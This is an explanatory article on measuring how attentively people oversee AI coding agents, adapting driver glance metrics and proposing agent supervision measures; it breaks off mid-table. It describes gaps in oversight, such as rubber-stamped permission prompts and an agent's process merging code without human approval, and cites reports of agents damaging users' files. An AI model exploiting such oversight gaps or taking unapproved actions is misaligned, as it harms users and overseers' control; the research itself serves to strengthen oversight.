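# Measuring how closely people review AI agent output, by analogy with driver glance behavior

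## Human review of AI agents and the comparison with driving

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, and works through a task in many such steps with little instruction in between. Users usually have to oversee their agents by approving or refusing single actions, checking on work in progress, and reviewing the results. It is hard to tell from outside how closely they do this. Traffic researchers have a similar difficulty with drivers, so they film drivers' faces, measure how often and for how long their eyes leave the road, and relate those glances to crashes. Whether the same approach could work for people who supervise agents is an open question.

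Most of the evidence comes from programming, which is also where agents are used most. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of how people use the company's models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls on its public API. A tool call is one action an agent takes through a tool, and the tool output is what comes back, such as the contents of a file or the result of a test.

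### One task, and the places where a person can step in

Suppose a developer who maintains a membership club's billing software asks a coding agent to write a function that adds up a member's charges and distinguishes approved, refunded and cancelled amounts. The developer can exert some control before the agent starts by writing a file of standing instructions, listing things the agent must never delete, or correcting a plan the agent drafts.

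The agent begins by reading the files that deal with charges. Each read is a tool call, and the calls and their outputs scroll past in the session window. The developer doesn't have to do anything at this stage. They can watch, interrupt, or step away.

The agent's next step is to run the existing tests, which may trigger a permission prompt, a request that halts the agent until a person approves or rejects one action. According to *permission modes*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, the agent in Manual mode shows a prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The developer sees the text of the command and approves or rejects it. For many commands, the prompt also has an option that approves the command and switches the whole session to a mode with fewer prompts.

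The agent then edits the code. The developer can inspect each edit as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed, and can either approve edits one at a time or let them through and read the diff afterwards. When the code is ready, the agent submits a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before merging it into the shared code. A reviewer, who may be the same developer or a colleague, reads the diff, checks the logs, and approves or rejects the merge. But *Guarded Commits* (2026), a proposal for sturdier approval records, points out that the agent's own process may hold the credential that performs the merge while the human reads the diff somewhere else, so the merge can go through without approval.

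For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. They sorted the oversight into control set up in advance, joint planning, real-time monitoring and review after the fact. The developers talked mostly about review after the fact. One went through the diff file by file, as with a colleague's code, and another claimed to read and approve every line. Real-time monitoring was rare and consisted of skimming the log. The researchers suspect this was because the developers tended to cut work into small pieces, so runs were short and a glance, or a look at the final result, seemed to be enough. Because these are heavy users describing their own habits in the summer of 2025, the study is better evidence of what kinds of oversight exist than of how common each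 one is.

The permission prompt, the one point where a person has to act, is also becoming less common. In February 2026 Claude Code still required manual approval of each action by default. In current versions, interactive sessions start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the person's place and routine prompts no longer appear. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the change as a response to approval fatigue, in which people who click through many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argued that good oversight requires only "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action. This standard is sensible but hard to measure, because a person who watches attentively for an hour and rightly never intervenes leaves the same record as one who has left the room.

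### What a recorded approval shows

A log typically records an approval as a time, an account and an action. This shows that a prompt or pull request was open and that somebody, or something acting for them, approved it, but not that anyone read the command. Software can record the key press, but it would need a camera pointed at the reader to record reading. A very short delay before the key press suggests that the person didn't read the command, since nobody reads a forty-line script in half a second, but a long delay is as consistent with a phone call as with careful reading.

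Reading the prompt might not have been enough, because a prompt can leave out what a command will do. Of the 290 reports of agents damaging people's files studied in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 involved approval prompts that were uninformative because they displayed commands but not their effects on the files. A request to run a Python file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. A developer could study that prompt for a full minute without learning what the code does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on the mental demands of overseeing agents, makes the general point that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight".

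### Rubber-stamp approvals

A rubber-stamp approval is an approval given without enough inspection to have noticed a material problem, whether or not there was one. Most rubber-stamp approvals of a good agent's work do no harm, so the habit can go on for months before anyone finds out. An approval of correct code alone cannot show whether the reviewer was paying attention. At least three different situations can produce the same log entry.

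In the simplest case, people approve an agent's request without looking closely at its content. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. Another often approved requests without much thought because they had work to deliver. About a fifth of the survey respondents who answered the permission questions said they approve by default. People are unlikely to overstate this habit, so the true share may well be higher.

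In other cases the reviewer looked at the output but did not understand it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the source of the billing task above, shows how this happens. In its laboratory experiment, 36 people who knew basic Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks did not catch. In the billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this fault. A test with one approved charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero and is not.

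In 65 of the 71 attempts at a task with a hidden fault, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum. In 35 attempts they produced evidence that could have revealed the fault, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant. Five is a small number, and the tasks were short exercises with faults the researchers had planted, but these cases show that a reviewer can have the right evidence and still approve the code. Nor can the reviewer be relied on to report the problem. Participants left the fault in place and rated their confidence in 43 attempts, and in 34 of those they rated it four or five out of five. Whether to call these approvals rubber stamps is partly a matter of taste, since the participants did inspect the code. The practical difference is that making such a reviewer look for longer may not help at all.

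Lastly, an approval can be quick because the action is familiar and safe. A developer who has seen the same test command thirty times that day, in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach), does not need to study it again. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, nearly all respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and more than four-fifths were more willing to approve requests in a controlled or isolated environment. Three interviewees said they pay less attention in such environments. This is reasonable because they did the thinking earlier, when they set up the sandbox or first read the command.

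As commands become familiar, developers can gradually stop looking at them. A developer who recognizes a known command at a glance, and who would stop at a strange file path in the middle of it, has inspected it enough. Approval takes the same half-second from a developer who would also have approved the altered command, and so has not inspected it enough. One of the interviewees worried about permissions at first, then found that the requests were all much alike: "So after that, I stopped caring". That remark could come from either kind of developer. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating a run of approvals as a settled preference, because it may equally come from fatigue or a deadline.

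### Why driving is a useful comparison

Traffic researchers had to solve the same problem, because a record of how someone used the controls does not show where their attention was. Their main method is the naturalistic driving study, in which they fit cars with cameras and sensors and record people's ordinary trips for weeks or years, with no experimenter on board. The largest American study was part of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2). The program's *Overview* lists data on speed, braking and lane position, along with video of the road and of the driver's face and hands, over some 35 million vehicle miles. The recordings include 1,541 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. That is enough data to compare where drivers were looking just before a crash with where they look when nothing happens, as the National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) did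 for rear-end collisions.

A person supervising an agent is most like a driver whose car keeps its own lane and its distance from the car ahead. For *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, Rau, Russell and colleagues lent ten such cars to 120 drivers from the Washington area for four weeks each. The drivers covered 216,585 miles, about a third of them with steering and speed both automated, and trained annotators coded 15-second samples of the video. Under the industry standard that defines this level of automation, the driver "supervises the driving automation system and intervenes as necessary". That description would fit a developer with a coding agent almost word for word, because the agent also does the work mostly well and the developer has to be ready to step in when it doesn't.

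Cars also have something like the approval click. The cars in that study alerted the driver when they detected no steering input or crossed a lane marking. A hand on the wheel is easy to sense, but it is only a proxy for attention. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes month-long studies by IIHS and MIT's AgeLab in which drivers learned to satisfy the reminders by nudging the wheel while busy with something else. Studies disagree on how much automation distracts people. Rau and colleagues saw no more side activity with the automation on than with it off, whereas the lead researcher on one of the IIHS studies, of drivers using Volvo's system, linked the technology to more distraction in all three groups. Steering-wheel data could not have settled this question, so researchers had to observe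 the drivers themselves.

Other papers have drawn on vehicles and similar machinery to think about agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) adapts the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise automated systems into seven stages of work with a coding agent, and notes that agents have far more freedom in how they carry out a task than those older systems. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) borrows the six official levels of driving automation to argue that some code needs closer human oversight than other code. Neither paper uses the comparison to measure where a supervisor's attention goes.

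No published study appears to have applied the full set of driver glance metrics to the supervision of agents. Dissanayake and colleagues come closest. Their participants wore eye-tracking glasses while the software logged their actions, but the analysis used general eye-movement rates rather than glances toward or away from what needed watching. Mitchell and colleagues propose several measures that need no eye tracker, including whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same and whether reviewers catch deliberately planted errors, but they report no trial of these measures.

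Two questions remain. The first is which glance metrics carry over to a person working with a terminal and a diff, since a driver watches one road and must respond immediately, while a reviewer can leave a pull request for days. The second is whether logs alone are enough to distinguish careful review from rubber-stamping. This second question is important because employers already have logs, and few could easily put cameras on their developers. Even the milder kinds of monitoring, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, are a form of workplace surveillance, and people who know that a metric is being tracked tend to change their behavior to improve it.

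## How driver glances are measured and linked to crashes

Researchers compute glance metrics from video of a driver's face. In the SHRP 2 cars, the camera recorded 15 frames a second, and trained coders later marked where the driver was looking at each moment in clips of the video. *In-depth Analysis of Crash Risk Associated with Eyes-off-road Duration* (Han, Guo and Klauer, 2023), a Virginia Tech report, describes the procedure. The coded clip runs from 20 seconds before a crash or near-crash (a conflict that calls for a rapid evasive maneuver) to 10 seconds after it. Clips of ordinary driving last 20 seconds. The coders chose among 21 locations, such as the road ahead, the rear-view mirror, a passenger, a cell phone, or the center stack (the panel of controls between the front seats).

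A glance is a coarser unit than a single eye movement. When people look at something, the eye rests on one spot long enough to take in what is there (a fixation) and then jumps to the next spot (a saccade). A glance at a phone includes the eyes' move to the phone and all the fixations on it, and ends when the eyes move away. Morando, Victor and Dozza (2019), in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, take this definition from the international standard. They explain that driving researchers usually work with glances because single fixations are hard to measure with an eye tracker.

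Han and colleagues then sorted the locations into on-road and off-road. They counted the mirrors, the side windows and the instrument cluster as on-road, because a driver needs them, and the phone, passengers, the center stack and loose objects in the car as off-road. When the eyes were moving, they labeled the frame with the place the eyes had just left. They dropped the frames in which nobody could tell where the driver was looking, which removed less than 1% of the coded glances. The drivers were looking straight ahead for a little over three quarters of the 120 coded hours.

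Other researchers count different places as on-road, and the choice changes the results so much that a figure for time off the road means little without a list of those places. Anderson, Glaser and Klauer (2024), in *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways*, scored the same 30-second clips twice. When only the road ahead counted as on-road, drivers who were steering for themselves spent an average of 4.6 seconds of each clip looking away. When mirrors, windows and instruments also counted, the average was 2.1 seconds.

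Coding glances by hand is slow and can't be used for warnings given while the car is moving. An eye tracker can classify glances automatically, but its signal needs cleaning. In the Volvos that Morando and colleagues studied, the tracker labeled a glance as on the path if it fell within an ellipse 20 degrees wide and 14 degrees high. The researchers then filled short gaps in the tracking, removed glances under 0.15 seconds as too short for a human eye to make, and treated off-path glances under 0.3 seconds as blinks. The resulting distribution of glance lengths agreed well with the hand-coded data from SHRP 2 and an earlier American study.

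### Four metrics from the same glances

Once each clip is a sequence of on-road and off-road glances, the arithmetic is simple. In an invented example with a six-second window, Driver A looks at a phone twice, for 0.6 and then 2.1 seconds, while Driver B looks at it three times, for 0.9 seconds each time.

| Metric | Calculation | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total eyes-off-road time | Sum of all off-road glances in the window | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
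| Share of time off road | Total divided by the length of the window | 45% | 45% |
| Single longest glance | The longest off-road glance in the window | 2.1 s | 0.9 s |
| Mean glance duration | Total divided by the number of off-road glances | 1.35 s | 0.9 s |

The first two metrics do not distinguish these drivers, although Driver A looked away from the road for more than twice as long at a stretch. The length of the longest glance shows this difference clearly, but it would hardly change if Driver B looked at the phone three more times.

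The length of the window also affects the results. A short window focuses on what happened just before the event but cuts off any glance already under way when it opens. Han and colleagues tried windows of 6 and 15 seconds and found generally higher crash odds with the shorter one, probably because it leaves out glances unrelated to the crash.

### Comparing crashes with ordinary driving

Drivers often look away from the road without crashing, so a glance at a phone before a crash doesn't by itself prove that the glance caused it. Researchers therefore also code windows of ordinary driving, called baselines, and compare them with the windows before crashes using an odds ratio. This is the odds of an exposure, such as a long glance away from the road, before crashes, divided by the odds of the same exposure in the baselines.

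Han and colleagues publish the counts used to calculate their odds ratios. Their crash window runs from five seconds before the event that set off the conflict, such as the car ahead braking, to one second after it. On roads with driveways, side streets or traffic signals, the driver's longest off-road glance lasted two to three seconds in 51 crashes, and no off-road glance lasted more than two seconds in 815. In baseline windows from normal driving, the counts were 126 and 14,405. The odds of the longer glance were 51/815, or 0.063, before crashes and 126/14,405, or 0.0087, in normal driving. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 7.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.1 to 10.0. For glances of three to four seconds the ratio was 18.7, but that estimate is based on 19 crashes and 18 baseline windows.

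Crashes are so rare that the odds ratio of 7 comes close to the ratio of the risks. A glance of two and a half seconds therefore goes with roughly seven times the crash risk of shorter glances or none, though the risk in any given six seconds remains tiny. In these data, 51 of the 177 windows with such a glance belong to crashes, but that share depends on how many baselines the researchers chose to include. If they had coded twice as many, the baseline counts of 126 and 14,405 would both have roughly doubled, and the odds ratio would have stayed about the same.

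The size of the odds ratio depends on what counts as a crash and on the type of road. When Han and colleagues added near-crashes and the mildest crashes to the same comparison, the ratio for a two-to-three-second glance fell from 7.15 to 2.9. Many studies have to include near-crashes to get enough cases, which partly explains their lower ratios. On highways without junctions or signals, only two crashes involved a glance of two to three seconds, too few to show whether the odds there differ from normal.

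The estimated risk of a glance also depends on which stretches of ordinary driving serve as the baseline. If young drivers crash more and look at their phones more, a random sample of everyone's driving will make phone glances look more dangerous than they are, because part of the difference comes from age. *An Analysis of Driver Inattention Using a Case-Crossover Approach On 100-Car Data* (Klauer, Guo and colleagues, 2010) dealt with this by comparing each driver with themselves. The 100-Car study was a smaller forerunner of SHRP 2, carried out in one part of the United States. For each crash or near-crash, the researchers picked baseline windows from the same driver at a similar time of day, on the same day of the week, and in a similar position relative to a junction.

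With matched baselines, looking away from the road for a total of two seconds or more within six seconds had an odds ratio of 1.6 (confidence interval 1.3 to 2.0). Over 15 seconds, a total of three seconds or more was enough to raise the odds by a factor of 1.3. The six-second odds ratio had been 2.1 with random baselines, and the drop to 1.6 is about what one would expect if random baselines exaggerate the effect a little. But matching raised the odds ratio for drowsiness from 4.2 to 38.7.

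Even a well-matched odds ratio describes only an association. Klauer and colleagues could not match on every factor, and they name traffic density as one they may have missed. Drivers also choose when to look away. In the SHRP 2 baselines, a single off-road glance of more than two seconds occurred in 1.1% of windows on straight stretches but in only 0.3% of those in which the driver was turning at an intersection. Most long glances in ordinary driving are therefore ones the driver judged safe, and the odds ratio partly reflects how often that judgment was wrong.

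### Length, history and timing

Researchers disagree about which metric to prefer. Klauer and colleagues wanted designers of in-car displays to assess total eyes-off-road time. They pointed out that the industry's existing rules, which limit a single glance to about two seconds and a navigation task to 15 seconds, had not been shown to relate to crash risk for any type of task. Han and colleagues preferred the single longest glance because its odds ratios were much higher, at 7.2 compared with 3.9 for total eyes-off-road time of the same length.

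Besides its odds ratio, the share of crashes a metric picks out also matters. In the same data, the total time spent looking away exceeded two seconds in 162 of the 915 crashes (17.7%) and in 3.9% of baselines. A single glance exceeded two seconds in 100 of the crashes (10.9%) and in 1.0% of baselines. A long single glance is therefore more strongly associated with crashes, but the total picks out more of them. By either measure, most of the crashes followed six seconds in which the driver had not looked away for more than two seconds.

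In *How Dangerous Is Looking Away From the Road?*, Liang, Lee and Yekhshatyan used the 100-Car data to compare 24 algorithms for predicting crashes and near-crashes from driver glances. The algorithms differed in how they used the length of the current glance, the history of earlier glances and where the driver was looking. Those that used the length of the current glance predicted better than those that used the history. Raising that length to the power of 1.5, which gives long glances extra weight, or weighting it by where the driver was looking made little difference compared with using the plain number of seconds.

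The National Academies study of rear-end crashes, often known by its subtitle *Safer Glances*, is consistent with this. It divided the 12 seconds before each crash, or before the moment in each near-crash when the cars were closest to colliding, into short windows. Looking away mattered most from three seconds to one second before that point. Drivers whose eyes were off the path for that whole interval had 5.9 times the odds of a crash or near-crash compared with drivers who looked ahead throughout. Adding what the driver had done earlier did not improve the prediction enough to justify the extra term.

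Looking away at some point was about as common among drivers who crashed as in the matched baselines. Only 9% of the drivers who crashed had kept their eyes on the path for the whole 12 seconds, compared with 12% in the baselines, counting a look in the mirror as off the path. The drivers who crashed had typically looked away just before the gap to the car ahead began to close, and did not look back until it was too late. According to the National Academies study, most of these crashes involved glances shorter than two seconds. A one-second glance at the wrong moment can be worse than a three-second glance on an empty road, and drivers cannot always know in advance when looking away will be dangerous.

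The researchers got their best prediction by combining three metrics. The first was the share of time the driver looked off the path between three seconds and one second before the crash. The second was the length of off-path glances over the full 12 seconds, though this is the mean length in the text and the longest in the tables. The third was an estimate of how uncertain the driver had become about the situation. It rises toward one while the driver looks away and falls toward zero while the driver looks ahead, so it stays high when the driver takes a long glance away, looks back very briefly and glances away again.

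The researchers compared models using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra terms. Lower scores are better, and they treated differences under 2 as negligible. The three metrics together scored 317.1, the critical two seconds alone 320.4, and the uncertainty estimate alone 345.9. The combination's 3.3-point improvement on the best single metric was therefore modest but not negligible. The uncertainty estimate might have done better had the researchers fitted it to the data instead of setting its rates by hand. A more serious limitation is that the model can explain a crash afterwards but cannot trigger an alarm in a car, because its strongest metric requires knowing when the crash will happen.

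### Thresholds and false alarms

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration recommended in its voluntary 2013 guidelines for in-car devices that drivers be able to complete a task with glances away from the road of no more than 2 seconds each and 12 seconds in total. The 12-second limit applies to the whole task, however long it takes, so it is not comparable with the totals within periods of 6 or 15 seconds that Klauer and colleagues linked to crashes.

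Han and colleagues looked for thresholds for a camera system that alerts drivers who look away for too long. They raised the cutoff for the longest glance from 0.1 to 4 seconds in 0.1-second steps and recalculated the odds ratio each time. At intersections, the ratio began to rise steeply at 2.7 seconds and again at 3.7 seconds, and they proposed these as possible settings for the alert.

The estimates are less precise than their decimal places suggest. At intersections, the odds ratio was 5.7 for glances longer than 2.7 seconds (confidence interval 2.5 to 12.9) and 29.8 for those longer than 3.7 seconds (5 to 173). There were so few glances this long that a handful more or fewer could have moved either turning point. The analysis also left out some common types of crash, including those in which the driver runs into the car ahead, although a second analysis that included them gave similar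 turning points. The data still support the idea that risk rises faster once a glance passes two or three seconds.

The researchers also calculated how often an alert would disturb people who were driving normally, by counting the off-road glances in the baseline clips that were longer than the threshold and dividing by the total driving time. A driver would get an alert every minute with the timer set at 1.4 seconds, every three minutes at 2 seconds, every 11 minutes at 2.7 seconds, and every 40 minutes at 3.7 seconds. All of these are false alarms in the sense that no crash followed. A driver who hears one every minute will soon ignore it or look for a way to turn it off, but a timer set at 3.7 seconds misses most of the glances that precede crashes. No threshold on glance length avoids this trade-off, because glances before crashes and glances in ordinary driving overlap so much in length.

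### The AttenD buffer

A fixed timer restarts from zero whenever the driver looks back at the road, even for an instant. AttenD, an algorithm for detecting distracted drivers, is meant to improve on this. Ahlström, Georgoulas and Kircher (2021), in *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm*, describe it as a time buffer that drains while the driver looks away and refills while the driver looks at the road. When the buffer is empty, the algorithm classes the driver as distracted.

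Suppose, purely for illustration, that the buffer holds two seconds, and that it drains and refills at the rate of one second per second. A driver who is typing an address into a navigation screen might look back and forth like this:

| Where the driver looks | For how long | Buffer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Road, for some time | – | 2.0 s (full) |
| Screen | 1.2 s | 0.8 s |
| Road | 0.5 s | 1.3 s |
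| Screen | 1.0 s | 0.3 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0.7 s |
| Screen | 0.9 s | Empty after 0.7 s |

The driver counts as distracted for the last 0.2 seconds, although none of the three glances was longer than 1.2 seconds and a two-second timer would never have gone off. If the driver had looked at the road for 1.2 seconds between glances, the buffer would have refilled each time and never fallen below 0.8. Here the algorithm penalizes the driver for looking back at the road too briefly to find out what the traffic has been doing.

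Some evidence suggests that hurried looks back at the road matter. Morando and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who got into critical situations had shown shorter glances at the road beforehand and had switched more often between the road and other things. The evidence from crashes for counting earlier glances is weaker, because in both the comparison of 24 algorithms and the *Safer Glances* models, the latest glance carried most of the information. These results suggest that including earlier glances in AttenD's buffer adds less than one might think, but they don't count against AttenD as a whole, because the buffer also takes account of the current glance.

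Another weakness of the simple buffer is that it works the same way on every road. Ahlström and colleagues therefore propose a version with several buffers, based on the theory of minimum required attention, which concerns what a driver needs to look at in a given situation. For instance, drivers need to check the mirrors and the sides more on an on-ramp, and the speedometer less when driving slowly. They tried this version in a simulator with 16 bus drivers, using the buffers to make sure that the drivers were attentive before taking back control from an automated system that had docked the bus at a stop.

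### Glances under partial automation

Driving with partial automation is the nearest match to supervising an agent. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied Tesla owners on highways around the moments when they switched off Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* covers 290 such moments, none of them critical.

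With Autopilot on, drivers took longer off-road glances than after they had taken over, and they looked less often at driving-related areas such as the mirrors. Their most frequent and longest off-road glances went downward or to the center stack, and 22% of those lasted more than two seconds. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022), a study of touchscreen use that summarizes MIT's Autopilot findings, puts the increase in these long glances at 425%. If both figures refer to the same glances, the share in manual driving was about 4%. The MIT researchers, quoted by ScienceAlert, add that drivers did not make up for the extra time off the road with longer looks ahead. These findings all come from the stretch of road around a planned handover, and people may behave differently in the middle of a long, uneventful drive.

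Anderson and colleagues found a similar pattern on ordinary streets. They compared 439 clips in which 12 Tesla owners had the automation on with 332 clips in which the same owners had it available but off. When only the road ahead counted as on-road, total eyes-off-road time in 30 seconds rose from 4.6 seconds with the automation off to 6.9 seconds with it on, and the average longest glance rose from 1.1 to 1.8 seconds. Drivers looked away slightly more often, about seven times instead of six, but most of the increase came from longer glances. The difference in total time nearly disappeared when they turned at an intersection, which suggests that they still paid attention when they thought they might have to take over.

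These drivers were not significantly more likely to be busy with a side activity when the automation was on (odds ratio 1.15, with a confidence interval that includes 1), which agrees with what Rau and colleagues saw. The Tesla clips show that people can do the same things with automation as without it, yet look away for longer while doing them. A researcher who only counted activities would have concluded in both cases that automation makes no difference. However, the sample was only twelve owners of one make of car, and the system in their cars did not monitor where they looked.

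The results from Volvo drivers are less clear. The cars that Morando and colleagues studied kept their distance automatically but only nudged the steering when they drifted toward a lane marking. With these functions on, drivers spent a smaller share of their time looking at the road, but individual glances at the road lasted longer than in manual driving. The share of off-path glances over two seconds did not rise significantly, perhaps because drivers still had to do most of the steering. Only three of the 17 drivers contributed to both conditions, so the study mostly compared different people. The study shows why one metric is not enough, since anyone who looked only at the length of on-road glances would have thought that automation made drivers more attentive.

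Habit also seems to affect attention. For IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, researchers followed people who used Volvo's later system, Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car centered in its lane. After a month, the drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. Drivers adapt to attention reminders too, as IIHS found with Tesla's, so reminders do not fully solve the problem. A measurement from someone's first day with an automated system may therefore be a poor guide to their behavior months later.

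None of these studies shows how dangerous the longer glances are under automation, because the odds ratios come mainly from people who were driving manually. A car that brakes for the vehicle ahead removes some of the danger of a three-second look at a phone, which is the danger the rear-end studies measured. Morando and colleagues note that drivers using adaptive cruise control tend to look up when they feel the car slow down, so they may look away from the road without missing the threat. But a driver who has stopped steering may need longer to understand what has gone wrong, and the Tesla owners had about three times the odds of having their hands off the wheel with the automation on. Either effect could be larger. To find out which is, researchers would need enough crashes and near-crashes with the automation engaged, along with baselines from the same kind of driving, and the studies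 described here were too small for that.

### Looking without seeing

All of these metrics are based on where the driver's eyes point, but people can look straight at something without taking it in. *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* (Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues, 2021) points out that an eye tracker objectively measures only gaze direction. Anything else is interpretation, including why the driver looked there, what they noticed in their peripheral vision and how their experience guided them. The paper argues that counting glance targets is not enough to answer such questions.

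In the *Safer Glances* data, the share of time drivers' eyes were off the path predicted crashes and near-crashes much better than what the drivers were doing. But adding whether the driver was texting improved the prediction, so texting seemed to carry a risk beyond the glances it caused. Talking on a phone was associated with a much lower risk of rear-end crashes (an odds ratio of 0.1), and glances did not fully explain that either. The researchers thought that mental load or motivation might play a role. They could combine activities with only one of their weaker glance metrics, because the coders had not recorded activities right up to the crash, so a better metric might have explained more of the difference in risk. They also warned that phone conversations could well raise the risk of other kinds of crash, such as those that begin with a missed traffic light.

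Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020), in *Measuring Driver Perception*, tried to test what drivers perceive. Thirteen drivers made 91 left turns at complex city intersections while an eye tracker recorded their gaze and the car's sensors detected other road users.

A minute after each turn, the drivers had to pick out pictures of the road users they had met from a set that included others. They had looked within two degrees of 73% of the road users who mattered for the turn but recognized only 36% of them. Drivers had looked at only 28% of the irrelevant road users, so gaze did indicate relevance, but it did not predict which road users a driver would later recognize.

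Drivers also recognized 18% of the road users who had never been within ten degrees of their gaze, presumably because they had noticed them in peripheral vision. A glance record would have wrongly counted all of these as missed. The experiment was small, and Stapel and colleagues concede that their recognition task was a poor measure and that scores were low overall. A driver who failed to pick out a cyclist's picture a minute later may have seen the cyclist, given way, and forgotten.

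## Translating glance metrics to agent supervision

Glance metrics measure how long a driver looks away from the road ahead, on the assumption that looking away is risky. The assumption is reasonable for driving because hazards appear on the road ahead and keep coming whether or not the driver is looking. People supervise agents in at least three settings, and the assumption holds in only one of them.

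### What counts as the road

When an agent stops at a permission prompt, the person needs to look at the request, meaning the text of the command, the files it would touch and the earlier steps that explain it. The agent does nothing until the person answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes long tasks in which the agent pauses, notifies a person by email or Slack, and resumes once the person approves. If the person opens the message an hour later, that hour with their eyes off the request carries no risk. The relevant measure is how much they read between opening the request and approving it.

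Supervising an agent is most like driving when the agent keeps running and the person can interrupt it. The stream of tool calls and outputs corresponds to the road. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a paper on instructions that let agents work without step-by-step prompting, describes this person as "on the loop". They watch alerts or a dashboard and step in only for exceptions, whereas a person "in the loop" approves every consequential action before it runs. Only 36% of the instructions in the public collection the paper examined included human approval, mostly for destructive, financial or external actions. Without an approval step, a mistake can cause harm before the person looks back.

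In the third setting, the agent has finished and a diff is awaiting review. The diff does not change, so the reviewer can read it in several sittings. As with the permission prompt, the question is how much they read before deciding, in this case whether to merge.

These settings overlap somewhat. A prompt may stop one agent while others carry on, and a developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said of agents working in parallel that "you can't really perceive that". Reviewing a diff also comes too late for some mistakes. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the finished code.

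How carefully a person reviews in one setting is also a poor guide to how carefully they review in another. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully checked all or most of an agent's code, 61% also said they often let some kind of action through without looking at it closely. The respondents were volunteers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform, so the figure may not hold for developers in general. But it compares answers from the same people, and it suggests that a single attention score for both diffs and prompts would hide a difference in how carefully people review each.

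### Measures for a running agent

The table below proposes an agent equivalent for each of the main driver metrics. These equivalents have not been tested. They require software that records when the pane showing the agent's activity is in view and when the agent acts. In the formulas, T is the length of the run, g₁ to gₙ are the lengths of the stretches when the pane is out of view, and m is the number of consequential actions, meaning those that are hard or impossible to undo.

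| Driver metric | Proposed agent measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Total eyes-off-road time | Share of the run out of view | (g₁ + … + gₙ) / T |
| The same, counted in actions | Share of consequential actions out of view | Consequential actions taken while the pane is out of view / m |
| Single longest glance | Longest unobserved stretch | The largest of g₁ to gₙ |
| Gaze just before a crash | Viewing just before an irreversible action | Seconds in view during the w seconds before each such action / (m × w) |
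| AttenD buffer | Stock of unread changes | Previous stock + changes made − changes read, never below zero |

The second row is included because agents work at an uneven pace. An agent can spend four minutes waiting for tests to finish and then delete two folders in a second, so the length of time a person looks away is a poor measure of what they missed.

Counting actions requires a list of the ones that matter. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces instructions that could serve as a first draft. They let the agent edit files and run tests freely but require confirmation for destructive operations such as dropping a database table, hard-to-reverse ones such as overwriting a project's shared history, and anything other people can see, such as a message or a comment. The list omits reading files, although this can expose a password, and a leak can't be undone.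 The developers whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed were also most relaxed about read-only access, so a measure built on this list would miss the same risk.

Viewing before an irreversible action has an advantage over its driving counterpart because software can often detect the action before it runs, while nobody knows in advance when a crash will happen. For example, an agent has to issue a tool call before it can delete anything. When the software detects that call, it could alert the person, or it could hold the action until they answer, which turns the second setting into the first.

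Unlike AttenD's buffer, the stock of unread changes recovers only as fast as the person can read. A driver who looks back at the road needs to know what the traffic is doing now, and the stretch they missed no longer matters much. But a developer who returns to a session has to catch up on the edits the agent made in the meantime, because they are still in the code.

### A ten-minute run

Suppose an agent runs for 600 seconds. The developer has its pane in view for the first 60 seconds, from 200 to 230 seconds, and from 540 seconds to the end. The agent takes irreversible actions at 50, 220 and 400 seconds.

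The pane is in view for 150 seconds and out of view for 450 seconds (75% of the run). It is out of view twice, for 140 seconds and for 310 seconds, the longest unobserved stretch. The first two irreversible actions happen in view, and the third happens out of view.

Calculating the stock of unread changes requires two more assumptions, that the agent makes an edit every ten seconds and that the developer takes five seconds to read one. The developer keeps up during the first minute, but by 200 seconds there are 14 unread edits. Half a minute of reading reduces the stock only to 11, because three new edits arrive while the developer reads six. The stock then climbs to 42 before the last look. When the run ends, 36 edits, or 60% of the total, are still unread, even though the developer is watching at that point.

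Two other invented developers supervise the same run. One checks regularly and has the pane in view for 10 seconds out of every 40, starting at 25 seconds. The other relies on alerts and has the pane in view only from five seconds before each irreversible action until five seconds after it.

| Measure | First developer | Regular checks | Alerts only |
|---|---|---|---|
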